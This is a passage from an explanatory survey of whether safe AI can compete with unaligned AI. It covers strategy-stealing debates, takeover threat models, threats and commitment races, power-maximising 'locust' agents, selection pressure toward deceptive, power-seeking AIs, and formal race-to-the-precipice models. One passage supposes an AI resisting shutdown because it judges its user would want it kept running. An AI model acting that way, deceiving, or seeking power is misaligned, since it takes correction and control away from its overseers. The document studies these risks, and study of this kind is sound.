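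The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the two sides would be competing for a nearly fixed prize, from the viewpoint of anyone who cares mainly about the very long run. Most of what matters to such a person would be distant resources, which one side or the other will get. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached.

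Dai doubted this even for distant resources, because rivals might burn much of what they own in the race to claim more. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to how much each has burned. In equilibrium, each burns half of its holdings and ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, when each could have had a whole one by splitting the second galaxy peacefully. Greenblatt guessed that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources would be enough to send probes at close to the highest useful speed, so burning more would gain little, but he said he had not looked into it seriously.

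The button game is a greater threat to Christiano's argument than the galaxy model. In the galaxy model, both sides waste the same amount and end up equal, so the safe side loses wealth but keeps its share. In the button game, the safe side loses everything because of what it cares about. Dai's later example doesn't show how often real contests work this way, and a majority that could take the button away from B would have no reason to surrender.

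### An AI that defers to its user

Dai had earlier objected, in an exchange under Christiano's post, that an AI which defers to a human inherits the human's mistakes. The resources that matter in a long contest include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop. If the user doesn't realise that one of these is valuable, a deferential AI may let competitors take it. An unaligned AI does its own planning, so it isn't limited by a user's judgment. Some of its strategies may also be too complicated for a human to understand, in which case a user could hardly tell a deferential AI to adopt them.

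Dai gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. You can see that your opponent is getting the better position, but knowing this doesn't help you do the same. Your only hope is to let your own AI make every move and play to win, regardless of your ideas about how to do it.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI can find its strategy by whatever method its rival used, so it doesn't have to watch the rival and imitate it. The user doesn't have to name the right resources either. Christiano wanted AIs to serve people's short-term preferences, including broad ones such as gaining influence they can use later and staying in control of it. He meant preferences on reflection, or roughly what people would want if they had thought the matter through. A user who can't tell which resources will be important still wants the AI to collect the important ones. If the user believes other agents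 are collecting more useful things, the AI would serve that user better by collecting those things too.

Dai suspected that Christiano was using two meanings of "short-term preferences". Christiano's earlier writings had described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI sounds safe, but it wouldn't win a struggle for resources. Christiano answered that he intended the narrow systems as steps in training. The AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgements about resources would reflect everything the unaligned AIs knew.

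What users would want on reflection can conflict with corrigibility. Dai asked what happens if the AI decides, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. An AI that served this preference would resist a person trying to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people's reflective preferences might turn out to be against corrigibility, and said designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case to be safe. But an AI that always obeys the person who can switch it off is again vulnerable to that person's mistakes.

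In another essay, Christiano had suggested that, with help from other AIs, a human could judge an AI's proposals as if she were as smart as they are. She could then approve a strategy she would never have thought of. This would answer the chess example if the helpers are trustworthy, but her control would depend on AIs whose reasoning she may be unable to check herself.

Dai and Christiano did not agree. Dai wanted a detailed account of what a person and an AI would do to match a superhuman strategy while the person stayed in charge, and Christiano did not supply one. It is also unclear how an AI would learn the way a particular person would reflect. It might learn that its user now wants to be able to correct it, but wrongly conclude that a wiser version of the user would not. This problem is smaller for Yudkowsky's kind of Friendly AI, which doesn't defer to a user, but its makers have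 to get its values right.

### Stopping a rival

Christiano ended his post by arguing that, in practice, a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Copying an AI that is preparing a plague, for example, would help no one. Stopping it doesn't require Taylor's symmetric game or fixed prize, but the majority does have to notice the danger in time and agree on what to do.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah state that ranks 178th in wealth per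 person. Similarly, Barak thinks a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it were the only one, but might fail in a world with many others.

Barak uses compute, the computing power available to run AI, as a rough measure of intelligence. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to keep people safe, and neutral users use the rest for ordinary business. The present order lasts because societies spend more on policing, defence and welfare than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Better AI multiplies what both sides can do. Barak concedes that it may help attackers more, which would change the ratio that defenders need, but he doesn't expect that ratio to change without limit. He also notes that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing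 the same number in many small ones.

Barak's division of compute shows that safe AI could hold most of the resources without using most of them for defence. Suppose attackers have 1 per cent of the world's compute, defenders have 2 per cent, and the remaining 97 per cent belongs to harmless AIs that write advertisements and schedule deliveries. Safe AI holds 99 per cent of the total, but the defenders have only twice as much as the attackers. The harmless AIs could help in an emergency if someone had prepared them for it. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of all compute to go to safety research, monitoring and protection at all times.

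Barak also rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which says that at some level of technology, civilisation will by default be devastated. If most superintelligences are aligned, he expects them to discover any dangerous technology first, such as a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons, and to give everyone else time to prepare. That seems likely if the aligned AIs do most of the world's research and actively look for dangers. But an early warning helps only if a defence exists and people put it in place. Barak takes some comfort from how quickly governments imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of his readers was less confident, and suggested that the number of people one evil person can kill has been rising as technology advances.

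North Korea is only a partly encouraging example. Other countries have contained it but failed to stop it from getting the bomb. Its rulers also have a country to lose, which gives them a reason not to start a nuclear war, while an unsafe AI might have no such reason.

### Good AIs against bad ones

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a similar view more bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted companies to release their AI openly, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter and better AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people. He still held that fears about AI are overblown in a speech at the 2026 UN Open Source Week, transcribed in the blog post *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

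The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if everyone could run the most powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly, then conceded that he considered guns a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. This doesn't really answer the objection. Besides outnumbering criminals, police forces have legal authority, organisation, better equipment and the cooperation of most citizens. Well-behaved AIs belonging to millions of different owners would have to acquire these other advantages.

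The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for thousands of years, and that this is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones. Critics replied that this history includes the slave trade and the conquest of the Americas, and that the trend may not continue when AIs can use strategies that humans never could. History does show that majorities can build institutions that last a long time. But it is weaker evidence about AI, because human criminals and tyrants had to sleep, could not copy themselves, and needed other people's help to do anything on a large scale.

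Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), considered in more detail what the institutions might look like. They worked with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, and distrusted plans that put one authority in charge. They described civilisation as an existing superintelligence made up of people and machines. It has no single goal, but to the extent that voluntary dealings drive it, it tends towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They thought strengthening this tendency would serve human values better than replacing it with one designed set of goals.

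Peterson and colleagues thought, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom did, that locking up the first general AI would not keep others from appearing. The only limits on each AI would then come from the systems around it, which would hold it to agreed rules. This requires computers that AIs can't easily break into. Peterson and colleagues said that most of the necessary techniques dated from the 1960s and 1970s, but that a multi-trillion-dollar industry had grown up on insecure foundations. They proposed growing secure systems inside the existing ones until they could take over, much as building codes make a city safer against earthquakes one renovation at a time. They doubted that a crisis would speed this up, because frightened organisations tend to put more effort into the methods they already know.

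For the related danger of molecular weapons, they suggested a network of automatic watchers that would also watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctioned. Its designers would work in the open so that people could trust it. Power over the network would be spread widely, but the network itself would have "an effective monopoly of force". So even this decentralised proposal relies on a force that can overpower any single member, as police forces do. Unlike the singleton in the first-mover argument, the network would not be controlled by a single mind.

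In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disputes the view, held by some people, that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He argues that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, because it may adopt dangerous aims of its own while pursuing a harmless one. We therefore can't infer how many AIs would be good from how many people are.

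Bengio also doesn't think that a majority of good AIs would be sure to defeat a few rogue ones. The rogue AIs could choose when and how to attack, and would choose whatever gives the attacker the greatest advantage. His main example is a biological weapon that an AI develops in secret and releases all at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human armies seldom use such weapons, largely because the disease could spread back to their own side. That risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

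## The case that an unconstrained AI has advantages a safe one cannot copy

Most of the eleven failures on Christiano's list come from what a safe AI values or from the people it serves, so they would remain even if people learned to align capable AIs.

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers, because AIs will do almost every job better. But the values behind the work could still be human. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. AIs could do the guard's part for everyone. Carlsmith then supposes that there is no alignment tax, and asks whether AIs with human values could still lose because of those values alone.

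Three of the failures Christiano describes have little to do with a contest between AIs. People's values may drift from one generation to the next. Institutions with narrow aims may outgrow those with better ones. If many civilisations like ours exist in simulations, it is hard to say what gaining influence would involve. He worried about all three less than about alignment.

### Something to protect

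A safe AI has to keep people alive. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people can't make the same threat back. Christiano noted that the advantage might also go the other way, because machines need complex infrastructure that may be just as easy to attack.

The safe AI has to keep people alive because they haven't finished working out what they want, so it needs to keep asking them and can't rely on a written record. Christiano thought an AI could put some people in cold storage and revive them after the danger had passed. He considered this workable, though most people would hate a world that required it, and he thought it almost certainly wouldn't be needed.

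If a safe AI does whatever its users want, an enemy can redirect it by changing what they want, without having to kill them. Users could protect themselves by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but Christiano pointed out that people would find it much harder to give up contact with one another than to hide from physical dangers.

Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined a world in which people are easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to anything subtler. Whoever holds the simple ideology can then gain influence by persuasion in a way nobody else can copy. He considered this ultimately more important than human fragility because it could matter before anyone has built a powerful AI.

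Yudkowsky's kind of Friendly AI acts on its own values, so it is harder to redirect by manipulating its users, but it still has people to protect. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on whether it has enough resources to defend them. If safe AIs hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and use a tenth of them on vaccines, shelters and guards, they still have about 89 times as much left as a rival with 1 per cent. But that surplus doesn't help them if no amount of resources can defend against a particular plague.

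### Threats

In another of Christiano's examples, agents with values X make up 99 per cent of the world and agents with values Y make up 1 per cent. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the X-agents refuse, they keep 99 per cent if the Y-agents are bluffing and lose everything if they are not. For this decision alone, the X-agents do better on average by giving in if they think the Y-agents are more than about 49 per cent likely to carry out the threat.

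The Y-agents have far less to lose, because they would have only 1 per cent of the world without the threat to destroy it. Even if they commit to carrying out the threat, they gain on average if the chance of X giving in is above one in fifty. The X-agents can't copy this strategy. They could form 99 groups the size of Y, but 99 groups can't each have half the world. If they threatened to destroy the world themselves, they would be risking their 99 per cent to gain Y's 1 per cent. Christiano had no firm opinion on how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

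One reply is that the X-agents should commit to never yielding to threats. If Y believes this, it has no reason to threaten them, because carrying out the threat would only lose Y its own 1 per cent. The X-agents lose nothing by this policy unless somebody tests it. However, it doesn't protect them against an agent that doesn't believe it or doesn't mind losing everything, and it works only if they commit before Y does.

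This last condition can start a race. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how they got into a situation. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, since the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

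AIs that only want to defend themselves could end up in the same position. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

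The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ a lot. Suppose neither AI gains anything without a deal, each could gain at most 100 points from one, and the second AI loses 1 point for every 2 the first gains. The Nash solution gives the first AI 100 and the second 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If the first AI uses Nash and the second uses Kalai-Smorodinsky, each will regard what the other considers a fair request as bullying, and when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

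Kokotajlo argues that even smart AIs may commit while they still know too little. As a group they would benefit from learning more first, but each benefits individually from committing early. He grants that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But an AI could make a permanent commitment by altering its own code, which no human can do, and might be harder to retaliate against. He was not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that a superintelligence could avoid it, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

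A corrigible AI would have particular trouble resisting threats, because its overseers could order it to give in. They could remove their power to give that order, but then they would also be unable to call off a pointless war.

### Scruples and the law

A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good AI isn't. Carlsmith also considers strategies that are harmful in themselves. If the most competitive way to run an economy involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, a safe AI that copies it causes some of the harm it was trying to prevent. Some people reply that free societies have so far done better than dictatorships. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of human history is too small a sample of the possible political strategies to be very reassuring.

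Experiments could partly settle how often a rule against lying would put an AI at a disadvantage. But a safe AI may also have to avoid some actions that its own values allow, because they are illegal. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) makes this argument about a defensive AI that does what its human operators intend. These people or organisations are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. An attacking AI can copy itself onto every server it breaks into, manipulate people and hire helpers with stolen money.

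The defender's options depend on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options outside them. A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after somebody has broken a law. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war, and it typically cannot act against its own citizens. A secret service may be able to operate outside local law, but discovery could also lead to escalation. Only an AI that had taken over the functions of a state, or closely advised its chief executive, could do everything the constitution allows. It is unclear whether voters would accept such an AI.

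If an AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner can give defenders permission to stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over, or may not believe it could. Defenders would then probably have to wait for the AI to commit a crime. If it could gain power entirely by lawful persuasion, the police would have no grounds to intervene.

otto.barten and Martin also give the other side of the comparison. A lawful AI may have access to money, staff and communication channels that an outlaw lacks. The public may trust it, and the authorities may cooperate with it. These are large advantages in a long contest, because an outlaw has to hide its income and can't ask a court to enforce its contracts. They matter less in a short one. otto.barten and Martin state what they call the single domain theorem, which is that if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover,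 the whole defence fails. This is true more or less by definition, but it explains why a defender's wealth and good name might not save it from, say, an engineered virus.

A legislature can remove a legal limit, unlike a moral scruple. otto.barten and Martin consider more permissive rules for defensive AI, but warn that these could be dangerous, and hard to pass unless the public understands the threat. An AI that broke the law without permission could meet so much resistance that it would have to take over the world to keep operating. The legal handicap is therefore smallest for a government defender that has prepared emergency powers, and greatest for a private company that notices an attack before the authorities do.

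### Recklessness and lack of reflection

An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but risky technologies that a careful one has to avoid. Even an AI that does care may take a bad gamble if most of the loss falls on others. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources finds a technology that has a 90 per cent chance of tripling its share and a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. Its expected share rises to 2.7 per cent, so it goes ahead. Everyone else faces a 10 per cent chance of death and a slightly smaller share if they survive.

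Christiano didn't think recklessness would decide the outcome, because it seemed to him much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are careless, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this depends on the technology of the day and that he could be wrong even about current technology. He was only comparing the two dangers, so his argument does little to reassure someone who thinks both are serious.

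An agent can also gain an advantage by not considering whether it objects to a strategy. Carlsmith imagines a strategy that causes a great deal of suffering. One agent thinks it over and declines, while another uses it without thinking, though it would have objected if it had thought about it. The second agent has made a mistake by its own standards but still comes out ahead of the first. A safe AI also has to use time and computing power to check that its successors still share its values. An agent that doesn't care what its copies or successors come to value may save that effort.

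A commenter on Carlsmith's talk described how this might happen in space. If the first probes to arrive claim the distant galaxies, people who wait to launch until they have decided what the galaxies are for will arrive late. Acquiring flexible influence avoids this problem only if people are willing to let an AI claim the galaxies before they have decided whether claiming them is right.

### Consumption

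People want good lives now as well as influence later. In the last of the eleven failures he lists, Christiano supposed that humans have 99 per cent of the world's resources and invest a tenth of them in shaping the long-run future, while an unaligned AI has 1 per cent and invests all of it. The humans then invest 9.9 per cent of the world's resources and the AI invests 1 per cent, which gives the AI about 9 per cent of the total investment and the same share of influence over the future. If the humans invested half of their resources, the AI would get only about 2 per cent.

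Christiano thought the AI would gain this advantage only once. He suggested treating people's long-term preferences as belonging to a separate, smaller group of investors. That group starts with 9.9 per cent and can copy everything the AI does from then on, including saving, so its share should hold steady. The majority could also recover some of the loss by taxing savers. His argument assumes that people settle the division between spending and saving at the start. If they kept spending some of the investors' money to live better, the AI's share would keep rising.

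Dai found the answer too glib. After enough thought, people might conclude that they should have given the long run much more weight, but by then they would have lost a good part of the universe. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the future, and was particularly worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Nine per cent is still a small share, and people would have received something in return. The case is more worrying in combination with others on the list, because an AI with 9 per cent of all long-term investment can probably make a more frightening threat than one with 1 per cent, and has more to spend on persuasion.

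### Locusts

Carlsmith asks what would happen if an AI wanted only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls such agents locusts, though he later wondered whether "power maximizer" would be a better name. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, wants resources so that it can turn them into paperclips. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let an agent travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would think this insane, but a locust would do it and might reach the next galaxy first.

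Two countries that build up weapons out of fear of each other would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things, so both gain if they can make binding promises to stop. Dai's two players, who each burn half their holdings in a race for a second galaxy, are in a similar position. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these losses, partly because better technology may make it easier to coordinate. But a locust likes building weapons and burning galaxies, so a treaty to prevent that waste wouldn't leave it better off.

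Whether locusts would win depends on the physics of space travel and war. People often tell Carlsmith that defence has the advantage in space, and he is surprised by their confidence. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent, and concluded that letting locusts do as they like would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with a small fraction of its resources, because an attacker has to send its forces so far. The commenter admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack, in which case defence would take far more resources.

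The figure of 80 per cent is one person's guess, and a strong defence wouldn't help the safe side everywhere. It would protect the galaxies that safe AIs already held, but also any that locusts had reached first by burning the ones behind them. So defence would keep the loss small only if burning a galaxy gave little extra speed, which is close to what Greenblatt guessed in his reply to Dai's model.

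Carlsmith concedes that he chose the example to be difficult. It would be very surprising if no possible values had an advantage over yours, and an opponent of strategy-stealing can pick the ones with the largest advantage. Many bad AIs would have handicaps too, such as scruples or something fragile to protect. If nobody builds a locust and nothing turns other AIs into locusts, the example doesn't matter much in practice. But he also thinks AIs may face steady pressure to become more like locusts. An agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values them only as means, and the advantage may grow as it values them more.

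### Does selection favour selfish AIs?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can happen without genes if the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some spread better than others. AIs could meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on whichever worked best, and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected companies and armies under competitive pressure to choose AIs that gain power and deceive when that is useful, even if nobody sets out to build a selfish one.

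Hendrycks used "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Animals cooperate mostly with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. He doubted that either kind of cooperation would protect people, because AIs will resemble one another more than they resemble us, and we may have little to offer them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a general answer to this kind of worry in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). He was responding to Scott Alexander's fear, in the essay "Meditations on Moloch", that competition will destroy everything people value. Millidge points out that plankton compete as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single species of plankton has replaced all the others. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. He also argues that competition produced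 human kindness. A cooperating group is far stronger than the same number of individuals fighting one another, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty, along with anger at cheats.

Millidge says that this works only if agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, can communicate and have something to gain from trade. They also can't be so clever that they can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, because then they don't need rules of thumb such as "don't steal". AIs may not meet all of these conditions. Two AIs that care only about paperclips and staplers have less to trade than two people with many interests. But AIs may be able to read each other's minds directly, which would make deception very difficult. And an AI that is stronger than any other single AI may still be weaker than the others combined.

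This is a good answer to the claim that competition always destroys cooperation, but it does less to show that people would benefit. AIs could be loyal and even kind to one another and still have as little use for humans as Hendrycks expected. Christiano's list includes the related danger that unaligned AIs may cooperate better than people do. If their goals are easy to write down, they can agree on an exact compromise and act as one, while humans argue about how to govern a joint project. He doubted that this would be a big problem, because people already have tolerable ways of cooperating to gain influence that they can divide later.

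A member of Carlsmith's audience asked why competition between AIs wouldn't reward goodness, the way markets reward companies that make what people want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. Unconscious AIs that maximise staples and paperclips could trade very efficiently with each other, and new factories would open to supply them, but that market wouldn't have to benefit anyone else.

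### Restraining competition

If some unsafe AIs have advantages that no safe one can copy, the remaining option is to stop them from competing. Christiano had already argued that a majority could shut down a harmful minority. Carlsmith considers going much further, with an authority that could forbid anyone to create locust-like agents, or limit space colonisation, reproduction, technical progress and the build-up of military power. He concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such restriction, at least against locusts.

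Such limits require remarkable foresight, and the authority would have to enforce them through internal conflicts and unforeseen events. Selection could also continue inside the authority, as officials or AIs that valued power for its own sake rose through its ranks. Its rules would bind only the rivals it could reach. Asked about alien civilisations, Carlsmith accepted that a peaceful one would lose to a mature civilisation of power maximisers or get caught in an arms race with it, though he guesses that no aliens are close enough to matter.

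He is just as worried that restraint might succeed. He compares restraint to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for more control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they may get a totalitarian one, or a merely incompetent and stagnant one. Guilds and monopolies have often kept out newcomers who would have done better. A world safe from locusts might have no growth, experiment or discovery.

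How much of this risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be terrible, but he doesn't assume it would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so many of them would be highly intelligent. If consciousness comes with such intelligence, they would be conscious, and they might be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. He still wouldn't risk unlimited competition, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be very bad.

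Narrower limits would be less dangerous. If locusts are the only serious problem, an authority could ban them and leave everyone else free to compete. One questioner compared this to what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, and Carlsmith largely agreed. But voters can remove an elected government that limits monopolies, while an authority strong enough to suppress locusts everywhere might be as hard to remove as the singleton that Sparrow objected to. People would also have to trust it with that power before they knew how it would use it.

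## Does building safely lose the race?

Even a safe AI with no value handicap can lose if the alignment tax makes its builders finish too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the worry: "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Whether they do depends on how much time safety takes and how developers react to one another.

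### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

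Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If it is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point on a scale of ten. If it is close to 0, the teams are about equally able, so cutting safety is the only way to get ahead, and they all end up taking no precautions.

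In the simplest case, two teams have enmity 1 and *µ* = 2, and at first nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If both teams start at full safety and one lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra point of disaster risk, which cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so both stay fully safe.

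If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while one with 0.5 suspects it is behind and lowers its safety to 0.25. The more capable team always wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If all capabilities are public, the leader can choose its safety level based only on the size of its lead. For example, a team that is 0.4 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.4. The other team could catch up only by giving up all its precautions, which would make its own AI certain to cause a disaster, so it doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the other team would have a reason to compete. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

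The same formulas give the risks for other cases, with *n* as the number of teams and *µ* still at 2:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ* / *en* | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
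| Everybody's | lead / *e* | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because each team wins less often. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team among five that gives up a point of safety gains half a point in its chance of winning. But it would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by only a fifth of a point. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

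In these solutions, reckless teams do not beat careful ones. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team wins, and it is also the most careful. The danger is that the winner lowers its safety standards because another team is close behind.

A team that refuses to lower its safety standards loses more often. Suppose one of the two teams in the example always takes every precaution, however low its capability, while the other still sets its safety at half its capability. The careful team then wins a quarter of the time instead of half. Its victories carry no risk, but its rival wins more often. These effects cancel, leaving the chance of disaster at one in three.

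### Can rivals slow down together?

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas real companies can watch their competitors and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model of two profit-seeking firms, and the result changes.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate *β*.

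Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to a single number, the effective hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing by both firms is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these values, the firms may end up either racing or keeping a safe pace.

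In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level and both keep pace with safety, each earns 0.40 in total for every unit of its starting profit rate. If both race, each earns 0.34. Both would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that slows down when its rival will race regardless does slightly worse than if it had raced too.

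Enough shared danger can make selfish firms slow down without any regulation. In the cooperative solution, the leader lets the follower catch up and the two then advance together, so the leader doesn't lose the race by waiting. This works only if safety is not too far behind, because a leader already well above the threshold would have to wait so long that it prefers to keep going.

The two models also differ on the effects of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities made disaster more likely, at least compared with knowing nothing. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy can make restraint harder, because a firm that hides its newest models can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because teams in a single round of competition use the information to judge how much safety they must give up to win, while firms in a long competition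 can also use it to check that their rivals are still holding back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much more pessimistic result that players race however large the catastrophe might be, provided the winner gains a sizeable advantage. A catastrophe that harms everybody is just as bad for a player when its rival causes it, so the risk gives the player no reason to prefer coming second. This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless, and it fails if slowing down makes the rival slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore seems the better guide to companies that release a new model every few months and can catch up with one another, while the more pessimistic one fits a fast takeoff that gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage.

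*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in a race. Participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. These results fit both the 2013 model, in which weaker teams gamble, and the idea that each side's restraint depends on the other's. But people playing a game have much less to lose than a company or a government.

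### The price of one developer's restraint

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long three companies would take to get from AI that can automate the engineering work behind AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the pace for all of them in their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent.

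The 18 months and the 75 per cent are figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not forecasts. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies would choose to race at that speed. The effect of slowing down on a single company is more useful for judging whether safety loses the race. A company that halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, from 50 to 25 per cent, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because its stock of computers keeps growing. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The slower company's chance of winning the commercial prize would therefore fall from 33 per cent to about 27 per cent if its two rivals carried on as before.

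On these assumptions, a company that holds back is at a large disadvantage but can still win the race. Holding back also achieves much less than a rule that applied to every company, because rivals slow down only partly, if at all. Gan finds a similar problem with requiring more safety work without limiting speed. If every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, and it would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster. He therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

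### Does skipping safety save time?

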